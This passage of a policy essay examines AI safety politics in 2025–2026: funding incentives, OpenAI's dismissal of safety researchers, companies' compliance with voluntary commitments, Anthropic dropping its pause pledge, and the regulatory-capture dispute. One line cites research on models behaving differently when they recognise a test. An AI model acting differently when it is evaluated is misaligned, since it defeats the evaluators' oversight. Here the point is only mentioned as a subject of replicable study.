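Their answer about politicians is out of date, because legislators have since paid a lot of attention to catastrophic risk, from SB 53 to the federal bills of 2026. But that attention does little to support the claim that talk of catastrophic risk serves the industry, because the newer bills would let the government block a company's models.

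A company can also exploit a fear it didn't cause, so disproving causation doesn't fully answer the critics. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Research funding involves a clear trade-off, because money that Coefficient reserves for catastrophic risks can't pay for a study of biased hiring software. The Distraction Argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how philanthropists divide their grants than as an explanation of what legislatures do.

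Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers can still check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

People who stress current harms can also serve the industry's interests. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* suggested that Meta might like to see supporters of regulation fight among themselves. A company that dislikes regulation can use either side of this dispute, as it can use either of the two framings.

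### Evidence that doesn't depend on the researcher's motives

Researchers accused of exaggerating can reply that others are free to repeat their experiments. If a team reports that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a second team with different funders can repeat the experiment on the same model.

This reply works best when outsiders have access to the model. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that critical work on company systems is nearly impossible unless the company allows it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research from outside. According to TNW, their three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Funding from Coefficient made Redwood less dependent on OpenAI's goodwill, but few others could have checked its findings against the original records.

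Some people who call AI safety an unsolved problem want a policy that would hurt their own careers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, so financial gain seems an unlikely motive for his position.

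Not everyone who wants a halt is making such a sacrifice. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so people can get grants to argue for restrictions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who told Nolan that Anthropic doesn't speak for the safety community, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Stricter rules might increase demand for its work. But Adler and the protesters could mostly earn more by working for a developer, so money doesn't explain their views well.

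### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers inside companies can face the opposite pressure, to say less about what is wrong. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and consult public relations staff about sensitive topics.

In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

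The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep models monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

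Each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own version. Both versions could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other assessors work inside the company, which is some evidence that it didn't want to shut out scrutiny, though by then it also needed to repair its reputation.

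Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees will have noticed that contact with an outside evaluator can be risky. If some of them now keep quiet about failed safeguards, the public will hear too little about unsolved problems from the people best placed to know. The grant system may push researchers outside companies to say too much about such problems, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, because the groups know different things.

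### What advocates gain

Advocacy groups depend less on scientific novelty than research groups do, and more on keeping supporters angry or worried enough to act. Naming a company helps provoke both feelings. The Future of Life Institute pays people to make online content about AI, and according to Manifund its priorities include the industry's "race-to-replace", worsening harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. The first is a direct criticism of companies, while loss of control could be a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

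The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, can benefit from calling AI safety either an unsolved problem or an unused solution. It does technical research, which attracts money more easily if important problems remain open. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, whose supporters argued that companies should do what they had already promised, and in November 2026 it organised a public statement against Anthropic. A critic could say that it chooses its framing according to whether it wants grants or a law.

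Advocates of a halt can call AI safety both an unsolved problem and an unused solution. If nobody knows how to control a much more capable model, a company can still decline to build it, which requires no scientific discovery. To these advocates, companies are failing to use the only precaution they have. Developers can answer that if one company paused, its rivals would take the lead, so the disagreement is partly about whether stopping alone would make anyone safer.

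A group that both studies companies and campaigns against them has a conflict of interest when it reports results. If the Center for AI Safety found that Anthropic's safeguards worked well, publishing the result would weaken its own campaign, so readers could give the finding extra weight. If it found that the safeguards failed, readers should want someone with no campaign to repeat the test.

The center also has some influence over other people's funding. Manifund lists it among nine organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited in 2026 to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Another is FAR.AI, a research group whose main supporters include the same fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The panel's opinions aren't binding, and in a small field the people who understand a proposal are often the applicant's friends or competitors.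 Still, the arrangement could favour work that established groups already consider important.

Funders can also make advocates more cautious. The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements it found objectionable. Campaigners who depend on such donors have a reason to name a culprit, but they may lose funding if they do it in inflammatory terms.

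## Words against conduct: promises kept, promises dropped and positions reversed

Outsiders can partly check a company's claim that its existing practice proves it is responsible. The best check so far concerns the promises that developers made at the White House in 2023, which Senator Wiener later cited as evidence that his bill would be easy to obey. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, of which Apple was the last.

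The promises are loosely worded, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes, so leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

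Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points (three questions for each of sixteen companies). Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. Limiting access to a file and watching for insider theft are ordinary security measures, so immature science is a poor excuse for the low scores. Secrecy is a better one, since the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, and a company with good security may not want to reveal how it works. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

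High scores are hard to interpret too. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a promise had changed a company's conduct, and yes-or-no questions can't separate a thorough safety test from one that barely qualifies. The largest developers could at least document most of what they had promised. The figures give much less support to the claim that the whole industry already behaves responsibly.

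### How much the safety frameworks promise

Keeping a promise proves little if the promise was small. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with risk management in other industries and graded them on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The marks are low partly because the standard is demanding. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, through a scheme that one of the graders, Siméon Campos, had helped design. A more useful figure is what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median.

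| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

A company can't easily call a commitment premature when a competitor has already made it. The gap between the median and the ceiling therefore mostly reflects commitments that some companies have made and others haven't. The gap between the ceiling and 100% could come from missing science, a reluctance that all twelve companies share, or criteria that don't suit AI.

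These grades measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Vague wording makes the difference hard to detect. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its word. Because vague frameworks are hard to violate, they weaken laws such as SB 53, which fine a company for violating its own framework.

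### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the changes. About two months later, Anthropic, which they had ranked first, weakened its own commitments. This was the most important such change, though Anthropic did explain it.

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes.

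| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it can't put the required safeguards in place | No such promise |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment, once its models became capable enough | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | No duty at this level |
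| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| A rival with better safeguards | No promise | A serious effort to match them, if the cost is comparable |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on particular models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that it didn't know how dangerous its models were. They now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

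This reason is weaker than it seems. Anthropic says it had responded to the ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The ambiguity spoiled a different part of the plan, in which a model would clearly cross a danger threshold and Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

The other reasons were that the federal government had moved slowly and that one company could not meet the policy's later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

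Most of what Anthropic had learned since writing the first policy in 2023 was about politics rather than AI. It says it recognised at the time that it might never manage some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those were needed. Its stakes had changed much more, because a pause was a remote possibility in 2023, but by early 2026 its models were approaching the thresholds. The company said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

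Impossibility also explains only part of the change. The security that RAND described may be impossible to build, but any company can stop training a model. Anthropic objected that if it stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred a flexible system to being tied to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind once he heard the Sirens, and a promise to pause was useful because a company might also change its mind when the time came to keep it.

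People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the website LessWrong, one commenter pointed to an earlier article that promised to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others don't delay".

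Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, and that the main change was to the starting point. Under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas under the new one it begins with its existing safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them, either that competitors are doing so or that it has a clear lead. The two policies could still lead to the same decision in a given case.

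They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company was admitting that its promise could bias how it read its own tests. That admission goes somewhat against its interest, but it was also a convenient argument for loosening the promise.

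Another solution to the same problem is to let somebody else judge the tests. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic said this was because there were no well-established organisations to do the job. By November, OpenAI had arranged for four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company, so at least some groups must have been able to do this kind of work.

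Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Both views could be right, since if the promise was never credible, removing it was honest, but Anthropic had already benefited from the reputation that came with it.

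If competition really was the obstacle, Anthropic should have wanted laws that would make every company slow down together. In March, Williams and Freund thought it was doing less for such laws than its own argument implied. Its efforts improved afterwards. In June its chief executive wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems and that the company was asking states for tougher rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, partly because they had been advancing very fast since the summer.

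These later statements fit the reason Anthropic gave in February better than they fit a simple wish to escape restrictions. But Amodei's explanation of the earlier caution slightly oversimplifies it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for avoiding prescriptive mandates, rather than presenting disclosure merely as the most it could get. In October, a month after Amodei's call to slow down, the company's filing for its share sale still suggested to Mowshowitz that it would not slow down alone.

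### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

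The accusation that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledge to pause is partly right. Anthropic did weaken the pledge, but it announced and defended the change in a long public post. The accusation about self-improving AI is better supported. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's complaint that Anthropic presented such AI to investors as a core advantage, and Mowshowitz had read the filing in much the same way. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still think it safer to build it first, but Anthropic is asking investors to fund that work.

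Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, with 34%. "Not a safe AI company" is an absolute judgement, so critics can cite that score in support of it without disputing supporters' claim that Anthropic ranked first.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include founders of PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. People with opposite interests are less likely to share a bias, so their agreement should count for more than that of a single faction. But the text makes several accusations. A campaigner may have signed because of the dropped pledge, and an accelerationist because of the lobbying for regulation, so the signatures don't show that both believe every accusation.

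Some signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which promotes openly released models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Most of the mathematicians and philosophers on the list had nothing obvious to gain, though they probably knew less about Anthropic's conduct than its competitors did.

Amodei had already responded to similar criticism in the September essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had always put substantial effort into studying AI's risks and telling the public about them, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking toward them. He also wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing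 (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic had implied for more than two years that it was willing to hold models back, and it now put more weight on being required to.

### OpenAI, from licensing to global standards

OpenAI changed its positions in a less orderly way. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing AI models above a certain level of capability. That month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight". They warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology and admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for the public to set the limits.

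Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require a licence. The company may have been consistent, since its main argument was that such rules should be federal, and a person can want a federal licence while opposing a state law. But its letter also warned that the bill could slow innovation, an objection that applies to a federal licence too.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, a law regulating AI became more likely, and OpenAI's attitude to regulation cooled. In 2023 licensing was an idea, mainly for systems that didn't exist yet, and a leading company could expect to get a licence more easily than its challengers. By August 2024, SB 1047 was a finished bill close to passing that would have covered OpenAI's next models, so supporting regulation had much greater consequences for the company. New evidence doesn't explain the change, because AI models became more capable over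 the same period, which if anything strengthened the case for regulation that Altman had made to the Senate.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI moved back toward its earlier position. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, it called for coordinated national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting. Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

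By then the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI both new evidence of danger and a reputation to repair, so its case alone can't separate the two explanations. Comparing it with Anthropic helps a little. Anthropic had no such attack to recover from, yet Amodei also began calling for slower progress that September, citing the speed of recent advances. Because the two rivals changed direction in the same month despite their different circumstances, evidence that both could see was probably part of the reason. But they also shared some interests, since both faced growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of a federal law.

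OpenAI's conduct only partly matches its new statements. When Altman addressed the Security Council, the company had halted training of its most capable models, but only until 1 October. It is hard to judge whether it has slowed down since, because a promise to slow down can't be checked unless the company states its starting speed. The September document also lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal, and few things would speed up AI development more. Altman and Brockman still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

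Brockman's case is the most awkward. He was a major backer of Leading the Future, the network that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's safety law. The network wants national rules, so his donations and his essay don't strictly conflict. But the essay appeared four weeks after the midterms, when the money had been spent. Asking for global standards also demands little of him, because governments would need years to negotiate them, whereas New York's governor had signed Bores's bill in December 2025.

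### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation that a developer's warnings served its interests. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vice President JD Vance had similarly suggested in Paris that February that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

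Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He compared the law to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. He also thought that modest early rules could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that had hurt the nuclear industry.

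A company would reply as Clark did whether or not the charge was true, so it is more useful to ask what Anthropic would have done if Sacks had been right.

| If Anthropic were using fear to burden smaller rivals, it would probably have | What happened |
|---|---|
| Backed laws that apply to start-ups | SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Defended the most expensive parts of a bill | In 2024 it asked California to remove or soften most of them |
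| Preferred many different state laws, which small firms find hardest to follow | Clark said that a single federal standard would be better |
| Warned of dangers that others could not confirm | Federal officials later treated one of its models as a security risk |

The revenue threshold is the strongest evidence against Sacks's version. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* notes that the law also applies only to models trained with massive computing power, so a typical start-up has nothing to comply with. The burden falls on bigger companies, and is proportionally heavier for the smaller ones among them. If compliance cost $5 million a year, to use a made-up figure, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. SB 53 could therefore slightly discourage a medium-sized challenger, but that is far less harm than wrecking the start-up ecosystem.

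The amendments Anthropic requested to SB 1047 in 2024 support the same conclusion. Anthropic objected to a new state agency, strict test procedures and large penalties imposed before any harm occurred. A company that wanted to use the bill against weaker rivals should have welcomed all three, since it could handle them more easily than its rivals could.

Those requests led other critics to the opposite charge. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of systematically trying to weaken or kill strong safety laws in California, New York and Europe. It also says that Clark falsely claimed New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies. Even if the claim was false and reflects badly on Clark, it doesn't fit Sacks's theory, because a company that secretly wanted to burden small rivals would have had little reason to complain on their behalf.

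Both sets of critics could be right if Anthropic wanted laws strict enough to make its rivals do what it already did, and no stricter. This more modest version of the accusation fits the company's remark that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. If it is true, Anthropic should never support rules that go beyond its own practice. Since the middle of 2026 the company has asked for tougher laws. If those laws would require things that Anthropic doesn't yet do, such as independent tests that could block a release, its support for them would be evidence against even this version.

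Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, but Senator Wiener had begun trying to regulate frontier AI without its support. He said he based SB 53 on the advice of the governor's working group.

As a venture capitalist, Sacks makes money when the start-ups he invests in grow, so he had a financial reason to oppose rules that he thought would hurt them. The administration he worked for was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and it had just lost in California, where Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks before Sacks's post. Yackee found that losing groups are more likely to perceive capture. None of this makes Sacks wrong, and the thresholds and amendments are better reasons to doubt him than his investments are.

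### The administration changes its mind

The fear-mongering part of the charge had its hardest test a few months later, inside Sacks's own administration, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, but most of the account concerns public acts.

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways to exploit software. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, citing security. Officials discussed a formal government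 review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs.

New evidence is the most natural explanation for this first step. The change came soon after Mythos and concerned the danger that Mythos had revealed. Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The administration also had strong reason to doubt Anthropic, because it was in court defending its decision to call the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. Officials who disliked the company and had mocked its warnings still began to act on them, which is good evidence that the warnings, at least about hacking, were not merely marketing.

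Political pressure explains the timing less well. Voters were turning against AI, but Platformer describes a backlash mainly against data centres, which reviewing a model's hacking ability does not address. If officials had mainly wanted to please those voters, they would more likely have started with electricity bills or jobs.

A change of personnel, rather than of anyone's views, may also have contributed. Sacks, one of the loudest sceptics, had recently left his post for a seat on a scientific advisory council and so no longer spoke for the White House on AI.

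Officials also stood to gain from a review process in ways that had little to do with safety. Control over releases would give the government leverage over AI companies, and critics feared it would use that leverage to punish companies whose models gave answers it considered "woke". The White House worried about Mythos partly as a customer, because Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve government users.

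The change was also narrow. That same spring, Trump officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would have required safety measures and transparency from AI companies. If Mythos had led the officials to think that AI developers needed more supervision in general, they should have eased off. They seem to have accepted the evidence that some models were dangerous, but they still wanted Washington, not the states, to decide what to do about it.

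Politics probably mattered more by the autumn. The president and the heads of leading AI companies signed their voluntary accord five weeks before the midterms, when regulation was popular, and the text contained no dates. But the administration added deadlines on 3 December, a month after the election, which suggests the accord was more than an electoral gesture.
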